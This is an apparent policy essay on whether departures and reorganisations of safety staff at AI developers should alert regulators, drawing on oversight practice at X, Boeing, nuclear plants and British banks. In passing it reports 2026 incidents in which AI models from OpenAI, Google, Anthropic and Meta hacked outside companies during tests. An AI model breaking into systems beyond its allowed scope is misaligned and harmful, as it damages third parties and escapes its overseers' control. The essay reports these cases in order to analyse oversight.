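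This rule directly governs a personnel change. It stops an ordinary executive from quietly dismissing a head of compliance who has become inconvenient. But the protection depends on the management body. After the takeover, Musk was both chief executive and sole director of the American company, so a requirement for board approval there would have left the decision to him. The rule protects compliance officers but not moderators, so a platform could keep a well-placed head of compliance and still cut the people who remove illegal posts.

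Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, included similar measures in the codes it issued under the Online Safety Act. The codes on illegal content, in force since March 2025, recommend that every service name a person accountable to its most senior governance body for complying with its duties. At least once a year, boards of large services should review how the company manages risk. Services that are large or face several kinds of risk should write down their senior managers' responsibilities. Those that meet both conditions should also have an internal function that independently checks whether their precautions work. This function reports to the governing body or an audit committee, much like the third line of defence.

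The codes also recommend that large or riskier services give their moderation teams enough resources to carry out the service's policies and meet its own performance targets. This is a sensible way to judge staffing without setting a minimum number. If a company promises to review reports within a day and regularly takes three, Ofcom can ask whether it has enough moderators. The weakness is that the company chooses the target. As with the European code for AI, a service can also use measures other than those recommended if they satisfy the underlying law.

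The British codes and the main European duties took effect after Musk's first cuts, so neither could have stopped them. The European duties have applied to X since August 2023, early enough to cover the later, smaller cut to its moderation team.

### What X was penalised for

The table sets out three penalties against the company and how each relates to staffing.

| Penalty | Grounds | Connection to staffing |
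|---|---|---|
| $150 million, United States, May 2022 | Using contact details collected for security to target advertisements | None; it came before the takeover |
| A$610,500, Australia, October 2023 | Failing to answer a notice about child sexual exploitation properly | Some of the inadequate answers concerned staff numbers |
| €120 million, European Union, December 2025 | Misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and restricted access for researchers | None of the three grounds |

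Australia came closest to penalising X over its staff. Before issuing its notice about online hate, the regulator issued one asking how many safety and public policy employees remained after the job cuts. It found X's answers inadequate and fined the company for them, but a complete and accurate response would have satisfied the notice however few employees remained. X challenged the penalty in court.

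In the European case, the Commission examined how much human effort went into X's verification badges. It calculated that X's reviewers spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each application, too little to verify anyone's identity (Fabbri, 2026, *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*). The Commission used that figure to help show that the badges misled users, but the number of reviewers was not itself a breach. The decision also named Musk personally, along with three companies, because he ultimately controlled the business, so regulators can evidently look past a company's formal structure to the person in charge.

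In July 2026, the EU accepted X's proposals for correcting these breaches (Boursorama, *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025*, 2026).

Two other European investigations could still touch on staffing. One began in January 2026, when the Commission started examining whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding the chatbot Grok, which users had prompted to undress people in photographs. Sigmalive's *Έρευνα στα συστήματα συστάσεων Grok και X βάσει του DSA* lists Article 42(2), which requires moderator numbers, among the provisions X may have broken, but the conduct described is a possible failure to send the Commission a risk assessment before introducing the features. The case was apparently still undecided on 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, treated it as a test of whether Europe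 can enforce its existing rules.

In the other investigation, opened in December 2023, the Commission asked about the moderators X had lost. That investigation still covers how X handles users' reports and illegal content, according to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. If the Commission finds that X left illegal posts online for too long, the staff cuts could help explain why. X might answer that software now does those moderators' work, and the Commission would then have to show that the software did it badly. The public may never see that argument, since the Commission generally keeps its requests and the companies' replies confidential.

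## Aviation, nuclear power and banking: regulators that examine reporting lines

Regulators began counting X's staff only after its new owner had dismissed half the workforce. In aviation, nuclear power and banking, regulators ask about safety staff and their managers even without recent layoffs, and companies must report some personnel changes. Congress ordered an expert panel to examine Boeing, and the panel spent a year investigating the company, including who managed the employees who certify its aircraft. US rules set a minimum number of operators for a nuclear reactor, and British banks must keep a map of their reporting lines for regulators. Evidence from US banks suggests that such structures may reduce losses, but it is far from conclusive.

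### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve aircraft designs in the United States, but it delegates much of the checking to the manufacturers. Under an Organization Designation Authorization, a unit of a company's employees can make findings and issue certificates for the FAA. Boeing has had such an authorization since 2009. Its unit has more than 1,000 members, who approve designs, witness tests and inspect parts. Boeing pays them, but while they do this work they represent the FAA and must act independently of the company.

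Like a safety tester at an AI company, a member of Boeing's unit may have to delay a colleague's product while depending on the company that employs them both for raises. But the unit member acts with the government's authority.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Some employees of airliner manufacturers work in units that carry out certification tasks on the FAA's behalf. The Act requires the FAA to approve new members of these units and lets it penalise supervisors who interfere with their work. It also required a panel of outside experts to review Boeing's safety culture and judge whether the way the company was organised allowed it to make sound decisions on the FAA's behalf.

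Boeing had reorganised before the panel first met in March 2023. It had created a board committee on aerospace safety and put all its engineers under the chief engineer, who reports to the chief executive. In 2021 it appointed a chief aerospace safety officer and separated the unit's administration from the design engineers and the business divisions. In 2022 it gave unit members an ombudsperson to advise them on problems at work.

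The panel published its results in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. Its members had read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and analysed seven staff surveys. They had also conducted over 250 interviews, each at least an hour long, with people from the assembly line up to the board and with FAA employees. They made 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

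On paper, the reorganisation had made unit members more independent. The panel agreed that there were now fewer opportunities to interfere with them or retaliate against them, but found that some remained, particularly over salaries and the ranking that decides who is furloughed first. The company supervisor who influenced an engineer's pay and career also helped to assess her work for the FAA. Some unit members said that after they raised concerns, their managers treated them differently or gave them assignments they had not asked for. Koenig (2024) reported that employees who check the company's planes questioned whether they could raise problems without fear of retaliation.

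When the panel asked, some engineers said they had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to their old ones. The written procedures that the panel reviewed also still described the previous structure. An authority that had asked Boeing only for its organisation chart would have wrongly concluded that these engineers were independent.

The panel also found that employees distrusted the anonymity of Speak Up, Boeing's channel for reporting concerns, and preferred to tell their managers. It could not verify that managers recorded those concerns or resolved them systematically. In some cases, the manager who investigated a report might also set the pay of the person who made it. California's SB 53 requires AI developers to run an anonymous channel. Boeing's experience suggests that a regulator should ask whether staff trust it.

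The panel considered the unit large enough, but experienced members had left or retired during the pandemic, and interviewees said that the company was not replacing them. An outsider could have learned little about this problem from the unit's size. Boeing had also weakened its expertise in human factors, the study of how people such as pilots use a machine. Its specialists had once worked closely together in the Seattle area, and the panel called their flight deck work the gold standard of its day. They then lost influence because the company reorganised, decentralised, downsized and moved its headquarters.

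That history is the closest parallel in aviation to a dissolved AI safety team. Boeing was trying to rebuild the expertise when the panel visited. But the panel did not show that the loss of expertise had caused any particular defect, and the law did not require it to investigate accidents.

The interviews are limited as evidence. Some employees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, and the panel acknowledged that its methods were mainly qualitative, so it could not say how common retaliation was. Boeing produced no measurements of whether its changes to the unit had worked, although a product safety score made up about 4% of its executives' annual bonuses for 2022.

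The panel also criticised the regulator. FAA employees described cases in which their managers, without consulting the unit members or the FAA's own oversight team, had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both. An independent safety employee inside a company can do little if the regulator she answers to sides with her managers.

The panel could only make recommendations, but the FAA and Congress followed up. That April, senators questioned three experts about the report at a hearing opened by Cantwell (2024, *Hearing on FAA Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Expert Panel Report*). In September the FAA accepted all 53 recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing, seven for itself and two for both. The agency is tracking each one until completion, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

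Boeing has a strong reason to cooperate because the FAA can take back the work it delegates. The agency took over the final checks on individual 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and let Boeing resume some of them only in September 2025.

### Minimum staffing at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses both reactors and the people who operate them. Its staffing rule, 10 CFR 50.54(m), dates from July 1983 and followed the accident at Three Mile Island, according to the NRC's *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants*. The rule sets the minimum number of licensed operators on each shift. A site with one running reactor needs at least two senior operators and two other operators. A senior operator must be in the control room whenever the reactor is running, and a licensed person must be at the controls.

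Operators run the plant, so they resemble the OpenAI staff who supervise a test more than those who decide whether a model is safe to release. A similar rule for AI would require a company to have qualified people on duty while its agents ran a dangerous test. California could then have asked OpenAI for the duty list for the July weekend when its agents attacked Hugging Face, without first finding a public promise about oversight.

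Under the NRC's *Notification of change in operator or senior operator status*, a nuclear plant also has to notify the agency within 30 days when a licensed operator leaves, moves permanently to another job or becomes permanently disabled. The notice mainly keeps the list of licences accurate, since an operator's licence depends on the job. The NRC can learn little about a plant's management from one notice, but if half of the plant's operators left, the plant would have to report each departure.

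A fixed minimum suits conventional reactors because their control rooms and emergencies are fairly similar. It suits new designs less well, and the NRC's *FAQs for New Reactor Operator Licensing* discusses how a plant can apply for an exemption. A newer set of rules, Part 53, replaces the table of numbers with a staffing plan. According to the eCFR, a company whose plant relies on operators to keep it safe in an emergency must explain why its proposed numbers, positions and qualifications are sufficient, and support this with studies of how people do the work. Where the design needs less human help, Part 53 allows operators to hold a different kind of licence, and the NRC requires the company to report their names every year, including who has joined and left.

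The staffing plan would be easier to adapt to AI than the fixed numbers. The European code of practice already requires resources to be appropriate to the risks, and a similar plan would make a company justify its staffing level. A developer might have to show how many alerts one person can review in a shift, or how long a team needs to test whether a model can help with biological weapons. The comparison is limited because a nuclear company can use a simulator to time operators' responses to a known emergency, while AI developers do not yet know all the kinds of emergency they could face.

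The NRC also acts when staff are afraid to speak up. Its rules forbid plants from punishing workers for raising safety concerns, and its inspectors ask staff whether they feel free to do so. If fear seems to have spread through a department, the agency can send the company a public letter about a "chilled work environment" and ask how the company will address the problem.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sent the Tennessee Valley Authority a "chilling effect letter" about its Watts Bar plant in March 2016. Control room operators felt pressure from managers outside the control room and did not feel free to object. The NRC can send such a letter without proving that anyone suffered retaliation, because operators who expect to be punished may keep quiet about a fault.

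The agency went further at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, where in October 1996 it ordered the owner to hire an independent organisation to oversee how it handled employees' safety concerns. The reactors were out of service, and the owner had to satisfy the NRC before restarting them.

Korbak has said that his former colleagues at OpenAI are now afraid to talk to outsiders. If they worked at a nuclear plant, government inspectors could interview them.

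### Named managers at British banks

After the financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission concluded that senior bankers had often escaped responsibility because nobody could show which of them had been in charge. The Senior Managers regime, in force for banks since March 2016, is meant to establish in advance who is in charge. Two regulators run it: the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises how they behave.

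Under the rules in force in 2025, a bank needs approval before appointing anyone to its most senior posts, which include chief risk officer and head of internal audit. It must write a statement of each senior manager's responsibilities and keep an up-to-date "management responsibilities map" of the whole firm, showing who is responsible for what and who reports to whom. Banks must also keep old versions of the map, so a regulator can compare those from before and after a reorganisation.

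When a senior manager leaves, the bank normally has seven business days to notify the regulators. If the notice will contain bad news, such as a dismissal or doubts about the person's fitness for the job, the bank must warn them as soon as practicable. It must also take reasonable steps to ensure the successor receives the information they need, including about unresolved problems.

If these rules had covered OpenAI's head of safety systems when the company reorganised in July 2026, it would have had to report Heidecke's departure within days, obtain approval for Glaese's wider role and revise its map to show safety under research. Jain could have filled in for up to 12 weeks without approval. The British rules cover chief risk officers because they list that post by name, but a law that covered only an AI company's top executives might miss a head of safety who reports to one of them.

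Regulators have penalised only a few individuals under the regime. In 2018, for example, they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, a total of £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter that criticised a recently hired colleague. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, formerly the chief information officer of TSB, £81,620. He had not taken reasonable steps to supervise a supplier before the bank moved its customers to a new computer system, and the move went badly wrong. The case against him depended on the bank having made one person responsible for that work.

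A map can be as misleading as Boeing's organisation chart if staff take their instructions from someone other than the manager it shows. But it commits the bank to one account of who is responsible for what, so a manager listed as responsible for a risk will find it difficult to argue later that a colleague was responsible.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of central banks and supervisors, recommends that a bank's board or its risk committee approve the removal of a chief risk officer. Its 2015 *Corporate governance principles for banks* also recommends that the bank disclose the removal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. Each country decides how to put the principles into law.

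The Basel Committee wants the supervisor to hear the reasons soon after a bank removes its head of risk management. The removal may be justified, for example because the officer was bad at the job. When OpenAI fired the three safety researchers, the company and the researchers gave the public conflicting reasons, and no authority had a standing right to ask for an explanation. The Basel recommendation would not have covered the researchers anyway, because it applies only to the head of risk management.

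### Did stronger risk officers help banks?

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, which held 78% of the American banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They scored the strength of each bank's risk management for every year from 1994 to 2009, using an index with six parts: whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, how their pay compared with the chief executive's, whether the board's risk committee had an independent director with financial experience, and whether the committee met more often than average.

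The outcome was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about a dozen days. For the average bank it was 4.7%. After adjusting for size, past losses and other differences, the researchers found that a bank one standard deviation higher on the index had a tail risk 5.4% lower the following year. When they compared each bank with itself over time, the reduction was 13.2%. That would cut the average bank's loss on a typical bad day from 4.7% to about 4.1%, a useful reduction but too small to save a failing bank.

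Banks that scored one standard deviation higher on the index before the crisis had, on average, 10.6% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008, along with fewer bad loans and higher profits. Ellul and Yerramilli caution that this comparison does not account for every difference between the banks and that the effect may differ in size in calmer times.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) don't include the reporting line in their main index. They infer a risk officer's power mostly from rank and pay, on the theory that a bank pays more to people whose opinion it values. In an internet appendix, they tried a version that also counted reporting to the board and got similar results.

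Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, tested the reporting line itself. They collected data on 372 US banks but could find out whom the risk officer reported to at only 85 of the larger ones. They then compared the banks' arrangements in 2006 with their stock returns from July 2007 to December 2008, allowing for other differences such as size and capital. Their first set of estimates for the 85 banks was as follows:

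| Arrangement in 2006 | Associated difference in stock return |
|---|---|
| Chief risk officer reports to the board | 24 percentage points higher |
| Chief risk officer reports to the chief executive | 28 points lower |
| Chief risk officer sits on the executive board | No clear difference |
| Board has a risk committee | 31 points lower |
| Each meeting of that committee per year | 5 points higher |

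On these figures, a risk committee had to meet more than six times a year before its bank did as well as one without a committee. Having an officer on the executive board made no clear difference. Both results suggest that a regulator should ask what a committee or officer does, as well as whether the bank has one.

The differences for reporting lines are very large, but they are based on only 13 banks. The risk officer reported to the board at seven of them and to the chief executive at six. With groups that small, a couple of unusually lucky or unlucky banks could account for much of the gap. The information also came from annual reports, so the study could not detect whether a stated reporting line was not followed in practice.

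Aebi and colleagues believe the reporting line matters because a chief executive wants growth, while a risk officer wants to limit the risks it brings. That is plausible, but it assumes that the board wants to hear about those risks. In some of the study's tests, banks with more independent directors did worse in the crisis, possibly because those directors had pressed for higher returns in the good years. A safety team that reports to a board impatient for a launch may be no better off than one that reports to the head of research.

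### Why the correlation may mislead

Careful banks may choose both a strong risk officer and safer loans. If so, their caution explains their lower losses better than the officer does, and forcing a reckless bank to appoint one would change little. The bank could give the officer a title and let its traders carry on as before.

Ellul and Yerramilli looked for this pattern in the Russian financial crisis of 1998. In the years that followed, the banks that suffered most had weaker risk management than other banks and improved it no faster, whereas they should have improved it most if banks learned from their losses. This fits the idea that each bank has a fairly fixed attitude to risk, which shapes both its lending and its choice of risk officer.

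Comparing each bank with itself removes the influence of an attitude that never changes, and the association remained, but the comparison does not rule out the influence of an attitude that changes. A new chief executive might hire a powerful risk officer and sell the riskiest assets in the same year, and the effect of the sale would then look like the officer's work. The researchers ran further tests and concluded that such changes could not explain the whole effect, though they acknowledged that the two explanations are very hard to separate. Aebi and colleagues had no suitable statistical method for separating them.

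The bias can also run in the opposite direction, because a bank that plans to take large risks has more reason to hire a strong risk officer. In Ellul and Yerramilli's sample, banks with less capital and larger trading operations tended to score higher on the index. Before Ellul and Yerramilli adjusted for such differences, the relation between the score and tail risk was too weak to distinguish from chance. Similarly, an AI developer might have the largest safety team because it is building the most dangerous models, so ranking developers by safety headcount could be badly misleading.

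Later studies of American banks had broadly similar results. Baugh, Ege and Yust, in *Internal control quality and bank risk-taking and performance*, found that banks which disclosed a serious weakness in their internal controls between 2005 and 2017 later took more risk and were more likely to suffer large losses. *Risk governance* found that banks performed better after their boards adopted formal practices for deciding how much risk to accept. Both results are also associations, but a supervisor can still treat a disclosed weakness as a warning sign even if it did not cause the losses.

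### What AI developers do not have

The NRC can keep a reactor shut, the FAA can stop delegating work to Boeing, and British regulators can refuse to approve a risk officer. These powers give a company a reason to answer questions about its organisation even when it has broken no specific rule. By contrast, a frontier AI developer in the United States or the European Union does not need a licence to train a model. The European Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk, but only after the company has gone ahead.

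Nobody needs a regulator's permission to run an AI developer's safety team, and nobody on the team acts for the government as Boeing's unit members do. If a manager overrules a tester at OpenAI, the tester can rely only on whistleblower laws and the company's procedures.

The NRC stations resident inspectors at operating nuclear plants, where they can watch the work and talk to staff every day. They can report problems to the NRC without the plant's consent. The outside evaluators that OpenAI agreed to admit in November 2026 are the closest equivalent in AI, but OpenAI negotiated the terms of their access, including limits on what Apollo Research may publish.

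AI also lacks an agreed standard for how many people a job requires. The European code's example of 20 business days for most model tests is a start, but it doesn't cover staff numbers. Researchers can hardly derive a standard from past results, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and most have not had a serious accident that the public knows about. Ellul and Yerramilli could try to do so for banking because they had 16 years of data on 72 banks, with a share price for every trading day.

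These older systems do not guarantee safety. Boeing had its FAA-authorised unit throughout the development of the 737 MAX, and the banks that failed in 2008 had supervisors. But a legislature could adopt one of their simpler rules without introducing a licence or a staffing standard. It could require a developer to tell a regulator when the person in charge of assessing its models leaves or gets a new boss, and why. The European code already expects signatories to assign that responsibility to an executive, so the AI Office would at least know whose departure to ask about.

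## Should a personnel change count as a governance signal?

An AI developer in the United States does not have to tell a regulator when its head of safety leaves, whereas a British bank must report the departure of a senior manager. The case for requiring AI developers to do the same depends partly on whether such a departure is a governance signal, meaning an observable fact that should change an outsider's estimate of how well a company controls its risks. The same question arises when a company dissolves a safety team or gives it a new boss. These changes are probably signals, but weak ones. They justify asking the company questions, but seldom justify more unless other evidence supports the same conclusion.

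### The argument

The case for paying attention has three premises:

1. People with authority carry out a company's safeguards.
2. When those people leave or lose their authority, the safeguards weaken before any harm appears.
3. Outsiders can see the change early and at little cost.

If all three are true, an authority that waits for an accident is ignoring a warning it could easily get. The argument rests mostly on reasoning, not on a study linking personnel changes to later AI incidents. The figures people usually cite, such as headcounts and company grades, do not test for such a link.

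### Teams with and without power

The first premise fits Twitter well, since the departures of late 2022 left no one responsible for many of its security controls. AI developers also depend on particular people. An automatic filter keeps running after its author leaves, but someone has to notice when users find a way around it.

It is less clear how much authority these people have, since OpenAI's leaders can reject the advice of its Safety Advisory Group. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) includes among its main recommendations that OpenAI remove this power. The index is a twice-yearly report card from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, and seven outside experts graded nine developers for this edition. While OpenAI's leaders can still overrule the group, an adviser's departure means losing knowledge and a possible objection, but not a veto.

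Under Meta's framework of April 2026, either the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk can demand more testing or approve a model. If the director left and Meta did not fill the post, the Chief AI Officer would decide alone.

A company might also keep a safety team for show. Outsiders would learn little from the closure of such a team, and its survival would mislead them. The index may have given companies too much credit for having safety teams. Its reviewers gave two Chinese developers, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, slightly better grades for their safety frameworks because they have dedicated safety teams, although neither has published a framework. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that its Safety Center has at least ten technical staff, who work on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from tricking a model into breaking its rules. That work is useful, but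 nothing in the description suggests that the team can delay a release.

Even a powerless team may do some good. A contributor to the online discussion *Do you think it would be better if no one who worked at OpenAI / Anthropic / Deepmind worked on safety?* argued that people in "ceremonial" roles can at least keep track of what a company is doing. The contributor also thought that researchers who build models would take the dangers more seriously if they ate lunch every day with someone who was worried. On this view, a company that closes a powerless team keeps the same formal safeguards but loses some observers and a little peer pressure.

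Some critics think safety research inside these companies does more harm than good. The essay *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* argues that methods for inspecting and steering models also help companies turn them into products. If so, losing a safety research team could reduce the danger. The objection is much weaker for staff who test models before release, since a company doesn't become safer when it stops testing.

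### Turnover, mergers and accidents

The second premise is the most doubtful, because people leave jobs for many reasons. OpenAI lost executives in sales, operations and applications in the same months as it lost safety staff. A safety head who leaves after a month's handover to an experienced deputy may not weaken the safeguards. It is more worrying if the post stays empty for half a year, or if the successor gets the title without the old powers. An authority therefore needs to know what happened after the departure.

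A company may also move its safety staff to strengthen them. When OpenAI merged safety and research in July 2026, it put both under Mia Glaese, who came from the safety side. Earlier that year, the company had told the Future of Life Institute that she led its alignment work, while Johannes Heidecke led safety systems. Although the merger looked like a demotion for safety, Glaese may be better placed than Heidecke was to stop a dangerous training run. But she is also responsible for finishing models, and her successor may have no background in safety, so the merger could matter more after she leaves.

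One later event supports the optimistic reading. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns its researchers had raised, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI's leaders were evidently still listening to some of their staff. But members of Congress and several states were already pressing the company about safety, so it might have stopped the launch regardless of who the safety teams reported to.

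The incidents of 2026 do not settle whether a personnel change should count as a governance signal either. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs of the Hugging Face attack well before the merger, and other developers had similar incidents without any publicly reported merger of that kind. KTVU lists Google, whose Gemini model hacked into three companies in May, and Anthropic, whose models hacked three organisations. Meta's model hacked another company, which Meta blamed on a misconfiguration during tests by an outside firm, Irregular, so a change among Meta's own safety staff would probably not have warned anyone.

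Testing the premise properly would require many companies, dated records of staff changes and an agreed definition of an incident. There are too few frontier developers for that, and even the bank studies, which had far more data, could not establish cause.

### What outsiders can see

The third premise holds for famous people. The press reported Heidecke's departure immediately, and the Financial Times reported the alleged end of the Preparedness team about two weeks later. A periodic survey is slower. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its index on 3 June, and the results were out by 7 July, when Axios published *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Three days later, Wired reported that Heidecke, whom OpenAI had identified to the institute as a safety leader, was leaving.

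If the two engineers who maintain a company's tests for biological dangers left in the same week, that might weaken its safeguards more than losing a well-known manager would, but probably nobody outside the company would notice.

Outsiders also find it easier to learn that someone has left than why. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risk. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that the signatories offered few details.

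David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, explained in The Atlantic in October 2026 why he had quit after three and a half years. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he thought AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's sprint from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule. OpenAI said it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

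An authority can learn more from Robinson's reasons for resigning than from the resignation itself, because it can check the reasons. For example, it could ask how many days his team had for each of the 12 reports and whether that number had fallen. If he is right about the culture, a company could also become less careful without changing its organisation chart.

The podcaster Rob Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, wants more staff to object loudly and sometimes to resign and speak out. He thinks this works partly because companies fear that employees will decide they are working for the bad guys, making it harder to keep and hire talented people. So an employee may resign in public to pressure the company as well as to inform people. An authority should check the accusations as it would any interested witness's account, since they may still be true.

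### An example with invented numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how much an authority could learn from a departure. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 developers (20%) weaken their oversight in a given year, and that the head of safety leaves 60% of those 200 companies and 30% of the other 800. That makes 120 departures from companies that weakened oversight and 240 from companies that did not. An authority that knows only that a company's head of safety has left should therefore raise its estimate of the chance of weakened oversight from 20% to 33% (120 in 360).

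Two out of three of these alarms are false. An authority also can't rule out weakened oversight when the head of safety stays, because 80 of the 200 companies that weakened their oversight had no departure. The chance that a company with no departure has weakened its oversight is 80 in 640, or 12.5%.

The result depends on how much more often safety heads leave the weakened companies than the sound ones. If ordinary turnover were so high that 50% of the sound companies lost their safety head every year, a departure would raise the probability only to 23%. To answer the objection about ordinary turnover, an authority would need to know how often safety heads leave sound companies, and nobody publishes that figure.

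Now suppose that 40% of the weakened companies and 10% of the sound ones move the safety team's reporting line. If a departure makes such a move neither more nor less likely within each group, then 48 weakened companies and 24 sound ones have both a departure and a move. For a company with both, the probability of weakened oversight rises to 48 in 72, or 67%.

The departure of a head of safety and a reorganisation of the safety staff are probably not independent signs. When the head leaves, someone has to take over the staff, and the company may use the occasion to reorganise them. A head of safety may also resign because the company has announced a new boss. At OpenAI both changes became public together in July 2026, as Stan reported, and they may have been parts of a single decision, so treating them as separate evidence could count that decision twice.

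The effect can be large. If departures often prompt reorganisations, the reporting line might move at 50% of the weakened companies that lost their safety head and 25% of the sound ones, even with the overall rates still at 40% and 10%. Sixty companies in each group would then show both signs, so the probability that a company with both signs is weakened would be 50% instead of 67%. If reorganisations followed departures equally often in both groups, the change in reporting line would add no information and the probability would stay at 33%.

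### Counting safety staff

An authority could watch the size of safety teams as well as their leaders, but it would first have to decide whom to count. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) made what she called a rough estimate in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. She concluded that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, and that spending on their jobs seemed negligible compared with the money going into more powerful models.

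Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a second-hand summary of a column, reports that the columnist counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of the safety staff were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which would leave roughly 170 at Google DeepMind and Anthropic together.

These figures are useful for showing large differences between companies. A company with three safety staff is in a different position from one with 200, even if both counts are off by a third. The figures are much less useful for detecting a change from one year to the next because, as Mentat points out, the summary figures come without a definition of a safety role. Alignment researchers, people who try to break models, moderators and policy staff do very different work, and a single total can hide heavy losses in one group,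 as it would have at X.

The safety team's share of the workforce can mislead too. Mentat notes that a few days after Olson's column, the press reported that OpenAI planned to nearly double its staff during the year. If the safety team stayed the same size, its share would fall by almost half without anyone leaving. Whether that is a problem depends on what the new people do. A larger sales force creates little extra work for safety testers, unlike a second research group training its own models.

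The Future of Life Institute already used a better definition in its survey of developers. It asked for the approximate number of full-time technical staff on teams that mainly research AI safety. It told companies to count each person once, by primary team, and to distinguish immediate product safety from longer-term research. Only Z.ai gave a number. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named or described their teams instead. A regulator could require companies to answer much the same question.

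This definition leaves out contractors and the security staff who watch for misbehaving agents, and it lets the company decide each person's primary team. It is also hard to apply to a manager like Glaese. Still, a company that had to use the same definition every year could not easily change its total by giving people new titles.

Even an accurate count would not show whether a team was large enough. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 51 experts, about half of them from AI companies, to rate 50 possible practices. One was that "a significant fraction" of employees should work on safety rather than on making models more capable. Ninety-six per cent agreed and nobody disagreed. But the survey did not define "a significant fraction", so an expert thinking of 3% and another thinking of 30% could both agree. The researchers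 acknowledged that the abstract wording of their statements had probably increased agreement.

### What the AI Safety Index scores

The Future of Life Institute grades companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment and governance. None of them measures the number of safety staff. "Departures linked to safety governance" is one of six kinds of evidence for a single indicator, which covers whether employees can raise concerns without fear. That indicator is one of four in the governance area, and the reviewers decide how much weight to give each.

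A company's overall score is the average of its scores in the six areas, so a departure can have only a small effect on it. If every reviewer responded to resignations by lowering a company's governance grade from B to C, the overall score would fall by about 0.17 points on a scale that runs to 4.3. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic was first with 2.66 and OpenAI second with 2.28, a gap more than twice that size.

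The institute's record of departures is also patchy. Its entry for OpenAI includes earlier resignations over safety but not the closing of the Mission Alignment team in early 2026. Its entry for Anthropic omits Mrinank Sharma, who led the company's safeguards research until February. Leaving both out is defensible, since neither is clear evidence of weaker safety work, but that is a judgment call, and another researcher might have included them.

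Several companies, including DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, had no reported whistleblowers, disputes or leaks. Some reviewers thought this left them little to assess, while others gave it some weight. The lack of reports might mean that staff are content, that they are afraid, or that hardly any of them work on safety. A regulator that relied on public resignations would have the same difficulty, because it would hear most about companies with many safety staff who are free to talk, and might conclude that those companies were the worst.

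The index offers better evidence on how policies differ from practice. The institute scored the written whistleblower policies of Google and Meta at 5.6 and 4.7 out of 10, near the top score of 5.7, which went to Anthropic. But reviewers found that the records of Google, Meta and OpenAI did not match their policies. They criticised Meta most harshly, which was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director.

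The institute also describes good practice as at least 70% of staff agreeing, in an anonymous survey, that they can raise safety concerns without fear. A sharp drop in that figure after a reorganisation would be much stronger evidence than the reorganisation itself.

### Four ways to respond

An authority that learns of a personnel change can ignore it, ask the company to explain it, or start an audit. A legislature can also require companies to give notice, so the authority doesn't have to rely on the press. The table applies these responses to the 1,000 imaginary developers.

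| Response | Companies examined | Weakened companies found | Weakened companies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore personnel changes | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Ask every company that loses its safety head | 360 | 120 | 80 |
| Audit companies with both signs, if the signs are independent | 72 | 48 | 152 |
| Audit companies with both signs, if departures often prompt reorganisations | 120 | 60 | 140 |

The table has no separate row for notice because notice only helps the authority find out about the changes. The table also assumes that an examination always reveals the truth, which overstates how reliable an examination by letter is.

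Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee came close to arguing that regulators should disregard personnel changes when they objected to the FTC's questions about Twitter's personnel. Musk would presumably agree, since he thinks safety departments have no power. An authority with few investigators might reasonably prefer to spend their time on models and incidents, which are more closely tied to harm, but it would then often discover weak oversight only after an accident.

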